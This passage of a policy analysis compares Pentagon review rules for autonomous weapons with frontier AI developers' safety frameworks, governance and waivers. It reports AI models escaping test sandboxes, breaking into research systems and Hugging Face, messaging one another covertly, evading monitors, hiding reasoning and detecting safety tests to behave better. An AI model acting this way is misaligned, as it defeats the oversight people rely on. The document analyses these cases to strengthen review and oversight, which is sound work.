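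During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet think it can trust a model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Models train without internet access. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it does. Some tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of work done with Codex, the company's programming assistant, to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI also installs the same classifiers it would use in a public release to guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

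The review before staff use matters a great deal because a model that passes it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. More evaluations, automated attacks on the safeguards and a system card come before public release, as do outside tests of the most capable models. The company also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during staff use. This sequence resembles the directive's move from plans to demonstrations, except that the dangerous system already exists at the first review.

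Some of these tests have clear failure conditions. OpenAI keeps teams of its strongest models trying to break out of the research environment, which fails the test if they reach the internet. In September, a model in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send a question to an external chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, and an outsider with access could verify this by timing it.

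The standard for release is less precise. OpenAI's 2025 framework bars the release of a model rated High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized." This is almost the Pentagon's wording, and neither sets a numerical threshold. A company that had spent heavily on a model could probably argue without much difficulty that its safeguards were sufficient.

The capability threshold itself still imposes a requirement. After its August warning about Astra, OpenAI ran more tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, the first of the company's models to do so. That finding obliged OpenAI to use stronger safeguards, but it left open how good those safeguards had to be.

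### Safety cases

A safety case must state its claims, such as that a model in training cannot reach the internet, and connect each one to evidence. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step in the argument. Test results alone are harder to challenge because nobody has said what they are supposed to prove.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The documents would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. OpenAI describes turning them into full safety cases as an aspiration, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behavior that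 nobody predicted.

This admission is frank and probably correct. An aircraft engineer can say which part might break and what happens if it does, but an AI developer has no such list of parts. A weak safety case can still be useful if it shows which step is weak and someone then has to decide whether to go ahead anyway. It becomes a formality if the team writes it after the company has set the release date.

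### When the test itself does damage

Weapons testers use ranges to keep the public away from what they are testing. AI developers thought they had similar protection, but in July, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that they broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be separate from one another, but they left one another messages on an internal service for software packages.

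The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before release. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a small number of test runs in which AI agents went well beyond their task and used their internet access against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designed the tests.

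The incidents give testers a reason to remove agents' internet access, but AISI's tests included it because real attackers have it. Without it, a test is safer but reveals less about what the model could do in an attacker's hands. The directive does not require senior approval before a weapon's first experiments, which is tolerable for a drone on a fenced range. But if a model can escape its test environment, it would make little sense to hold the first review after testing.

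Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, while computing costs rose and the models' abilities became harder to measure.

### The numbers for one model

One example of this evidence is AISI's pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model. The version tested had its safeguards switched off. Researchers asked it to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. An automated monitor watched the model's actions but could not read its reasoning.

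In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's actual escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Earlier models had reached less than 15%, and the newest model AISI tested, code-named Derwent, reached 32%. AISI did not disclose whose model it was.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one (0.36 × 0.45). The 16% is closer to what happened when researchers simply asked it to escape, but the 45% is a better guide to the risk if someone has found a way around the refusals. Neither figure measures how often the model would try to escape unprompted. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

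The 45% figure does not show whether the model passed, because AISI tests models but does not decide on releases, and the companies define their thresholds for this kind of risk in words, not numbers. A reader who finds 45% alarming and one who finds it acceptable in such a weak sandbox could both cite Anthropic's sabotage threshold. The comparison with earlier models is more informative than the figure itself, because it suggests that a monitor that was good enough a year ago may not be now.

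Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also write in the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they expected. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI saw such omissions only under explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often they happen in ordinary use.

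### Models that suspect a test

A missile test can mislead only because the test range differs from the battlefield. A test of an AI model can also mislead because the model may detect the test and behave better during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison, since their software recognized emissions tests and cut emissions only while the test was running. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but an AI model could do it without anyone intending it, because it may have learned what tests look like.

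In the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, 凤凰网 reports. Researchers cannot always tell whether a model suspects a test, because it may not write its suspicion down. This makes it harder to measure the effect of suspicion by comparing runs with and without it.

OpenAI has said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

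Such a test can still produce a clear and important failure, such as a model sabotaging its work even though it suspects that someone is watching. Good behavior is weaker evidence, because the model might have behaved well only for the test. The directive's standard on human judgment has the opposite fault, because a weapon would rarely fail it.

Developers can make tests more realistic. Small inconsistencies in the data or in the responses of simulated tools can reveal to the model that it is being tested, and replaying real Codex sessions should help prevent this. Developers can also monitor the model while their own staff use it, as OpenAI does. This probably provides the best evidence available, but a company gets it only after giving the model access to its systems. A model that misbehaves when it thinks testing is over would do so while it has that access.

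Outside assessors may help, provided they see more than the finished test results. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) that four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include secure on-site work and discussions with employees. Assessors who can see how a test was built and what the monitors found during staff use can better judge whether a model's good behavior is meaningful evidence.

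### When a weapon must come back

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved, so that it falls outside the scope of that approval. It then has to go through both checkpoints again. A weapon that becomes autonomous through modification also needs the review, unless an exemption applies.

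The list is sensible because it includes changes outside the weapon. The tank-hunting drone might be reliable in open country and perform poorly in a city with the same software. It might also become unreliable where it used to work if the enemy starts covering its tanks with metal cages. The directive requires the service to monitor for changes in design or environment that call for more testing, so an attentive program would notice the cages.

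If the Army retrains the drone's software on pictures of tanks fitted with cages, the drone may need a new review, because both its algorithm and the enemy's countermeasures have changed. But if officials approved a drone that recognizes this model of tank "as the enemy may modify it," the Army could say that the new version is within scope. The broader the first approval, the less often the weapon needs a new review. Careful officials would therefore write narrow conditions into the approval, including the kinds of terrain and disguise that the tests covered.

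A full review of every correction would conflict with the requirement that programmers be able to correct a weapon quickly. The directive addresses this by requiring retesting, but not a new review, for smaller changes. After initial operational testing, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to make sure that it has not damaged critical safety features. Testers must look for new operating states (conditions the system can be in), and the director of operational testing can require separate tests of each. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

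This arrangement works well if the service classifies its changes honestly. A small update goes back to the testers and a large one to the three officials. The weak point is a long series of small updates. Each may be too minor to "substantially differ" from the version before it, but after twenty of them the drone may be very different from the one the officials approved. The directive's wording covers this case because it compares the new version with the approved one, not the previous one, but someone has to keep making that comparison.

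### When a model must come back

Models change more often than weapons do, and in more ways. A developer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. The developer can also connect the unchanged model to a web browser or a laboratory's equipment, let it use more computing power on each problem, or have thousands of copies work together.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a change reopens the assessment if it might plausibly bring the model to a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then copy and run), and adding significant new features. An incremental update also counts if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. This is close to the directive's rule, since both depend on whether the old evidence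 still applies.

The rule takes effect only after OpenAI notices the gain. If the company expects a routine update to be harmless, it may test it only lightly and miss an unexpected ability. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards without making it more capable, because a little further training can undo its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It would therefore be safer to rerun the safeguard tests after every fine-tune, much as the directive requires tests of a weapon's critical safety features after every change.

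The need for a new review is clearest when a model gets new tools, because a model that can only talk is less dangerous than the same model with internet access and a company's passwords. OpenAI's review before staff use exists largely because the model's surroundings are about to change. According to a summary in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's policy on its legal duties also requires updates when a model's abilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

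A company could set a numerical threshold for computing power. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more hardware. It also called for one after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. These measures were crude, but a manager could not easily argue that a fivefold increase in compute was insubstantial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the compute thresholds in California and EU law to determine which models it covers, but the company's main safety framework does not depend on them.

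Training compute does not measure how a model is used after training. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Evaluators who tested one copy of a model for an hour might learn little about what such a group could do. A new review should be due when a company first offers a model at a much larger scale than it tested, even if the model has not changed.

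California's frontier AI law uses a standard much like the directive's. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The company therefore makes that decision itself, as an armed service initially does for a weapon.

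A commander must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. An AI company's customers are not under a comparable chain of command. They can connect a model to tools its developer never tried and use it in settings the developer never considered. OpenAI looks for dangerous use after release and can cut off an account. If a developer has published the weights, anyone can retrain the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot recall it after a later review.

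## Who decides, and what protects a reviewer who refuses

Standards such as "appropriate" judgment and risk that is "sufficiently minimized" leave a lot of discretion to the people who apply them, so it matters who those people are, whom they answer to, and what happens to them if they refuse.

### Three signatures

The Department of Defense directive requires three officials to approve a weapon before it enters formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the undersecretary for research and engineering before development, and from the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Any one of the three officials at each stage can block the weapon.

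Under the 2012 version, a single undersecretary handled technology and purchasing and signed at both stages. Congress later split that job in two. The second review now includes one official who has no earlier approval to defend, which is an improvement, though probably an unintended one.

Neither the lawyers nor the testers sign the approval. If a lawyer concluded that a weapon was illegal, that should still stop it, because the services may support only lawful weapons. A tester who thought the results were poor would have to persuade one of the three signers.

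The directive sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for settling disagreements, so an official can block a weapon by not answering. But all the signers serve under the secretary of defense, who could press a reluctant official to sign or have the directive rewritten, since it is only department policy. The veto is therefore much stronger against an armed service pushing a favorite project than against a secretary who wants the weapon.

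### The working group

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps the signers with the reviews. The policy undersecretary picks the group's chair and approves its charter. Four members come from the Joint Staff (the chairman's legal office and the directorates for strategy, communications and cyber, and resources). The rest come from the Pentagon's civilian offices, including those for testing and AI.

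The armed services have no seats in the group, which is sensible because they propose most of the weapons. Outsiders are also excluded, since every member must be a government employee or on active duty. The group's task is to help the signers consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests," which include getting useful weapons quickly.

The group can advise but cannot approve or block anything. It is probably most useful as a place for a tester or lawyer to raise doubts before the signers decide, but the directive does not require the group to record a dissent or pass it on. In August 2025 the department moved the AI office under the research undersecretary, so two of the group's seats now belong to one signer's organization.

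### A manager told to move fast

In the summer of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the organization around the signers. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo dated June 29, puts one manager in charge of most uncrewed systems. The portfolio includes smaller drones, most uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, swarm software, and defenses against enemy drones, but excludes major programs already under way. The hypothetical tank-hunting drone would probably be part of the portfolio.

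The manager decides when programs in the portfolio pass their milestones, including the one that begins formal development. The manager also sets safety certification standards, oversees operational testing and determines when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows, which is a real safeguard. But the same person is responsible for delivering the systems, under a memo that calls speed of execution "paramount."

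The memo doesn't mention the directive, so the three signatures are still necessary, but it makes refusing more awkward. On purchasing for these programs, the manager ranks behind only the secretary and the deputy secretary, and the acquisition undersecretary must support the manager. The undersecretary should refuse to field a bad drone but is also under orders to help deliver it. The vice chairman and the research and acquisition undersecretaries all sit on the manager's executive board, which the deputy secretary chairs.

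The memo doesn't list the policy undersecretary as a board member, although the deputy secretary may add members. This makes the undersecretary the most detached of the four signers, but not entirely so, because the policy office must coordinate all its policy on uncrewed systems with the manager.

According to Breaking Defense (2026), the manager reports directly to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg, whose office can also waive the senior review. Feinberg is responsible for the progress of the drone programs and could also excuse one of them from a review that was holding it up. The conflict between these roles is an inference from the organization chart, not from any known decision of his. The arrangement might help in some cases. The manager must brief the deputy secretary every quarter on operational test results, and a deputy who knows that a drone tested badly may be less willing to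 waive its review.

Another new organization may soon seek its own autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a four-star headquarters that would combine the military's scattered drone work by October 2027. The team building it reports directly to Hegseth, who wants the command to have "service-like authorities." The team's leaders wrote on November 30 that if Congress does not pass the needed legislation, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

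The directive does not list the new manager or the new command among the officials who must submit weapons for review. A weapon from either would still need approval, because the rule covers the whole department, but neither is explicitly required to request it. The overdue update of the directive could add that requirement in one sentence.

### Britain's sliding scale

In Britain, riskier military uses of AI need more senior approval. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, requires a risk rating for each use of AI, based on how serious and how likely the harm is. If the rating is "minor" or "moderate," the service or other organization concerned can approve the project or delegate the decision further down. A "major" risk goes to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. "Severe" and "critical"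 risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The British policy covers much more than weapons, including planning tools and software for personnel departments. A program that proposes targets would need a rating under this policy, but it might not need senior review under the American directive because it is not a weapon. The British also say their policy rests on "meaningful human control," a phrase the US government rejects.

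The weak point is that the approval level depends on the residual risk, meaning the risk left if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the British Army wanted the tank-hunting drone. The risk of hitting a bus might be severe, but the project team could add a boundary that the drone is not supposed to cross and rate the remaining risk as moderate. The decision could then stay within the Army. A senior reviewer ought to question whether the boundary will hold under jamming, but the team's confidence in it may keep the project from reaching that reviewer. Safeguards do not change who signs under the American rule.

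JSP 936 singles out AI used for "kinetic effects" (physical force) as needing special attention, but the rating still determines whether such a weapon goes to the second permanent secretary.

In other respects the British policy is stricter. If a system is doing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, its development or use must stop until the risk is under control. The board of each major defense organization must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement on AI ethics, backed by auditable evidence. Each organization must also appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and all had done so by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal. However, the ministry admits in its cover note that the policy is in many ways an "aiming point," because many of the tools needed to carry it out were still in development.

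An ethics panel with members from universities, industry and civil society offers advice and what the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) calls "constructive challenge." The American working group has no such outsiders. The ethics panel does not approve projects, so a project team can go ahead against its advice if the responsible official agrees.

### Who decides at the AI companies

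At the AI companies, too, one group usually assesses the model and another decides what to do with it. The table uses Anthropic's policy of October 2024 and Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, which both named the people or bodies responsible. Both companies have since revised these documents, so some details may have changed.

| Company | Who prepares the case | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
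|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board, which has a safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | One or more internal councils | Not specified |

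Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is the closest counterpart to the Pentagon's signers. Under the 2024 policy, this officer and the chief executive both had to approve decisions to train or release a model. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead, but they did not need the board's consent.

The current officer, Jared Kaplan, took the post in October 2024 and is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. His standing probably makes it easier for him than for a junior employee to refuse the chief executive. But he also helps lead the research that produces the models, so he is partly judging his own work.

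The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It can elect directors, who could replace a chief executive they thought reckless, but it does not approve models. Electing directors is a serious power, but too slow to be of much use if a release is due next week. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

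At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The group has no veto, so the chief executive could release a model against its advice. The clearest power to refuse a release belongs to a board committee that oversees these decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. To use that power in time, the directors would have to learn of a disagreement before the release, mostly from the managers they are supposed to check.

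The Israeli newspaper Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the risks of its models and developed ways to reduce them. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that the team's duties went to other groups. A team whose only job is to look for danger has less reason to play it down than a group with a product to finish. Still, the other groups may do the work just as well, and engineers who build safeguards may know best how to test them.

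Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, an "appropriate" governance body had to find a model's safety case adequate before general release. As written, this is stronger than OpenAI's advisory group, because the body decides rather than advises. But the framework named three possible councils and did not specify which would handle a given model, how its members would vote or whether Google's chief executive could overrule them. In 2025 a DeepMind co-founder led one council and DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chaired another.

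More people can block approval in the Pentagon's review than in OpenAI's. A weapon needs separate approvals from three officials with different jobs, while one OpenAI executive can accept a risk that the safety advisers would reject. The Pentagon's advantage is smaller if all three officials are under the same pressure to approve.

### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators have no vote at any of the three companies. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security specialists, which Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*) described as an advisory group. Neither the four organizations that OpenAI later invited inside nor the UK's AI Security Institute can stop a launch.

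Outside evaluators have more influence when they can publish. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate how it happened, and METR released a detailed report in late August. A published warning is harder for a manager to ignore than a private one, because customers, journalists and legislators can ask what the company did about it. But evaluators depend on the company for access, and one that expects to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

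The Pentagon's senior review has no comparable outside check. Outside experts could not easily examine a secret weapon, although some could get security clearances. If all three signers make the same mistake now, no outsider can notice it.

### Refusing and keeping the job

The directive lets officials refuse approval but does not protect them if they do. The undersecretaries are political appointees whom the president can dismiss at any time. The vice chairman has a four-year term, but that is little protection. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, less than halfway through Brown's four-year term.

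Hegseth also replaced top military lawyers that month, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Neither case is known to have involved an autonomous weapon, but an officer or lawyer with doubts about a drone the secretary wants would probably remember both.

A signer can lose influence without losing the job, because the secretary could leave a difficult undersecretary in place and give the important work to someone else. The memo on uncrewed systems already does this to a small extent by ranking the new manager ahead of the acquisition undersecretary, although its stated purpose is to deliver drones faster, not to get around a refusal.

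### Cutting the test office

The director of operational testing has more legal protection than most Pentagon reviewers. Congress created the post in 1983 because it worried that the people who bought weapons were also evaluating them. By law, the director reports findings directly to the secretary, without needing another official's approval, and sends an annual report to Congress.

The law protects the size of the director's staff less. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. A budget proposal would cut the office's funding by about two-thirds.

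The central office probably did duplicate some work, since the services run their own tests. But the services also want their weapons to pass, and the office exists partly to check the services' work. Autonomous weapons need more of this oversight than most weapons. Besides approving test plans and ordering retests, the office must help set the standards for testing them and judge whether the larger programs have tested realistically enough.

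With half the staff, the director could still object to a weapon but might have less evidence to support the objection, and an overworked tester might miss the flaw. That would weaken the review without anyone having to overrule a reviewer, whether or not anyone intended it. In his June letter, Senator Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new directive compressed testing, and the same question applies if the directive stays as it is and the testers leave.

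### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both accounts.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not publicly identify the information.

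Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

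Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have good motives and still send an evaluator something the company was entitled to keep secret, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened because there is no public information about what the three shared, what the policy said or how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

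The three are not known to have vetoed a release, and their jobs do not seem to have given them the power to. Their case matters here because outside evaluators depend on employees like them to explain how a test worked or where a safeguard might fail. The researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, colleagues who do not know what the offense was may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

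Anthropic's 2024 policy promised employees that they could report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, that they would be protected from retaliation, and that complaints about the responsible scaling officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticize an employer, in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises would help someone who reported a broken rule, as whistleblower laws might. They are less useful to a reviewer who thinks a release is unwise but cannot point to a rule it breaks.

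They would not clearly cover Korbak's situation either, because a promise against retaliation does not establish what an employee may tell an outside evaluator. A company could decide that in advance by listing what evaluators may see and naming someone who can quickly approve anything else. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. OpenAI announced its embedded assessments about five weeks later, and the employees who take part will need to know how freely they can talk.

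## Waivers and exceptions

The Department of Defense directive allows a waiver of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need." Any of the four officials who sign the approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense for one.

Waivers weaken each signer's power to block a weapon. Suppose the policy undersecretary refuses to let the Army field a tank-hunting drone that the other two signers want. Either of them can plead urgency and ask the deputy secretary for a waiver, which would override the refusal. The directive doesn't require the deputy secretary to hear from the undersecretary first.

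The armed services and commanders in the field can't request a waiver themselves, so they have to persuade one of the four officials to request one for them. A waiver can cover the approval before formal development, the approval before fielding, or both.

### What the waiver clause omits

The directive doesn't define urgency. The Pentagon already had a fast track for "urgent operational needs," defined as gaps that could cost lives or make a critical mission fail in a current or expected operation, but the directive doesn't tie the waiver to that process. A commander whose troops are under attack and an official worried about a war five years away could therefore both claim urgent need.

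A waiver also has no time limit. The deputy secretary may attach conditions, such as keeping the drone out of towns or having an operator ready to call off each strike, but doesn't have to. If the Army still owned thousands of these drones when the fighting ended, no clause would require the signers to review them. The clearest trigger for a review would be a modification to the drones, unless the new version was exempt or the deputy secretary waived the review again.

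### What still applies

The waiver covers only the directive's section on the senior review and the paragraph that requires the approvals. The Army would still have to design the drone so that people can exercise appropriate judgment over its use. It would also have to test the drone realistically, certify that its operators have had the right training, and have lawyers review it. The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The current version protects that review only by requiring it in a section the waiver doesn't cover.

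A weapon with a waiver is therefore still subject to most of the rules, but fewer people outside the Army have to check whether the Army followed them. The director of operational testing might not have to approve a small drone's test plans. The general counsel has a specific duty to coordinate on the legal reviews of weapons submitted for senior approval. If the deputy waives that approval, the Army's lawyers might do the review alone, though the general counsel would still have a broader duty to coordinate on significant legal issues. The preliminary legal review before formal development might not be required either, because the directive requires it only in the section that the deputy can waive.

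The time a waiver saves depends on how demanding the review is. If Horowitz is right that the review requires little beyond what every weapon must meet anyway, a waiver from the deputy secretary would spare the Army some paperwork and a wait for signatures, but the Army would still have to do realistic testing, which is the slow part. In an emergency, officials would probably want to shorten the testing too, which this waiver doesn't allow.

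### Notice to Congress

Congress began requiring notice of waivers in December 2025 through *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* (section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, now section 130g of title 10 of the US Code). The secretary of defense must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days after issuing a waiver. The notice must include the rationale, a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The law requires the secretary to send the notice only to the committees, so it may not become public.

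The duty also covers waivers under "any successor directive," so the Pentagon can't avoid it by replacing the current directive. An earlier law already required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received waivers. Section 1061 added legal reviews to those reports.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the new law doesn't require the secretary to tell the committees if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. An official could predict six months in good faith and then let the waiver run for six years. They suggest requiring an update whenever the department extends a waiver, and regular updates on any waiver with no end date.

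A waiver still carries political risk because the secretary has to notify Congress and give a reason, which legislators can compare with what happens later. The defense committees help decide the Pentagon's budget and can question officials at hearings, so a poorly justified waiver for one drone may cause trouble for other programs. But section 130g doesn't let the committees reject a waiver. To overturn one that the president supported, Congress would probably have to pass a law over his veto or cut off the money.

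The timing of notice to the committees matters most when the deputy secretary waives the second review, which comes before fielding, because a drone may have been in combat for a month before they hear about it. If he waives only the review before formal development, they could hear about a weapon years before anyone uses it.

The law also makes two other ways around a strict review relatively more attractive. A service that classifies its weapon as exempt needs no waiver and triggers no notice. And if the deputy secretary presses the three signers into a hasty approval, Congress may learn of it only from the annual report. Three officials must still sign a hasty approval, but it could hide the urgency that the department would have had to explain if it had used a waiver.

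### Stricter waivers on offer

The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced by Senator Elissa Slotkin, would tighten the waiver clause. Only the secretary could grant a waiver, for up to a year at a time, with notice to Congress within five days. The secretary would have to certify that "extraordinary circumstances" required the waiver and that the weapon was no more likely to act against the commander's intent than trained human operators doing the same job. Congress would also get the test results and a description of the safeguards.

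The error-rate condition is good in principle because it sets a pass mark, which the directive lacks. It might be hard to meet in an emergency, since someone would have to measure the error rates of both the weapon and the operators under equivalent conditions. Slotkin's waiver is also broader than the Pentagon's. It could lift a ban on lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision," whereas the current waiver does not remove the directive's requirement for human judgment.

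The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would let the secretary make an exception for a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if a completed review had shown it to be safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would first have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them could veto the exception by objecting within 30 days. This is a much stronger check than notifying Congress afterward, but 30 days is a long time to wait during an attack.

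The same bill is less strict about legal reviews. The research undersecretary could "temporarily waive" an updated legal review in response to "real-world conflict" or for "compelling national interest." As written, the waiver is for "longer than one year," which is odd for a temporary waiver, so the drafters may have meant "no longer than."

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill largely follows the Coons-Reed text, according to the Arms Control Association. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft doesn't directly address the directive's own waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary would keep the power to grant it.

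*Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes a bill that would normally require the Pentagon to give the congressional defense committees 15 days' notice before deploying AI for lethal targeting and other high-consequence uses. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could deploy first and notify the committees within 48 hours.

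The current administration already sets a time limit on another kind of waiver. The White House memorandum that ordered the directive's update also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. Waivers of that rule can last at most one year, and agencies must report them to two presidential advisers, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

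### When a competitor goes first

For AI companies, the nearest equivalent to urgent military need is a competitor with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework says the company may lower its own requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, with information to support that claim. The clause sets no deadline for the announcement.

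This is a judgment about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already there. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusals may do little more than send the attacker to the rival. The argument is fair for one company but becomes weaker when several use it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%. A second company calculates that relaxing its own safeguards would add only half a percentage point. If it and four others each relax their safeguards for that reason, and the risks are additive, the chance reaches 7.5%, although none of the five added much. OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival limits this added risk. Two companies that both followed it couldn't keep citing each other to justify weaker safeguards, but both could weaken their safeguards until they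 were only slightly safer than the most careless developer in the industry.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a broader exception. It recommends its safeguards to the industry as a whole, and the company's own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It doesn't include the conditions OpenAI lists.

Anthropic promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. By default, then, it is not bound by them and needs no waiver to fall short. OpenAI, by contrast, needs evidence that a rival has been careless before it can lower its safeguards.

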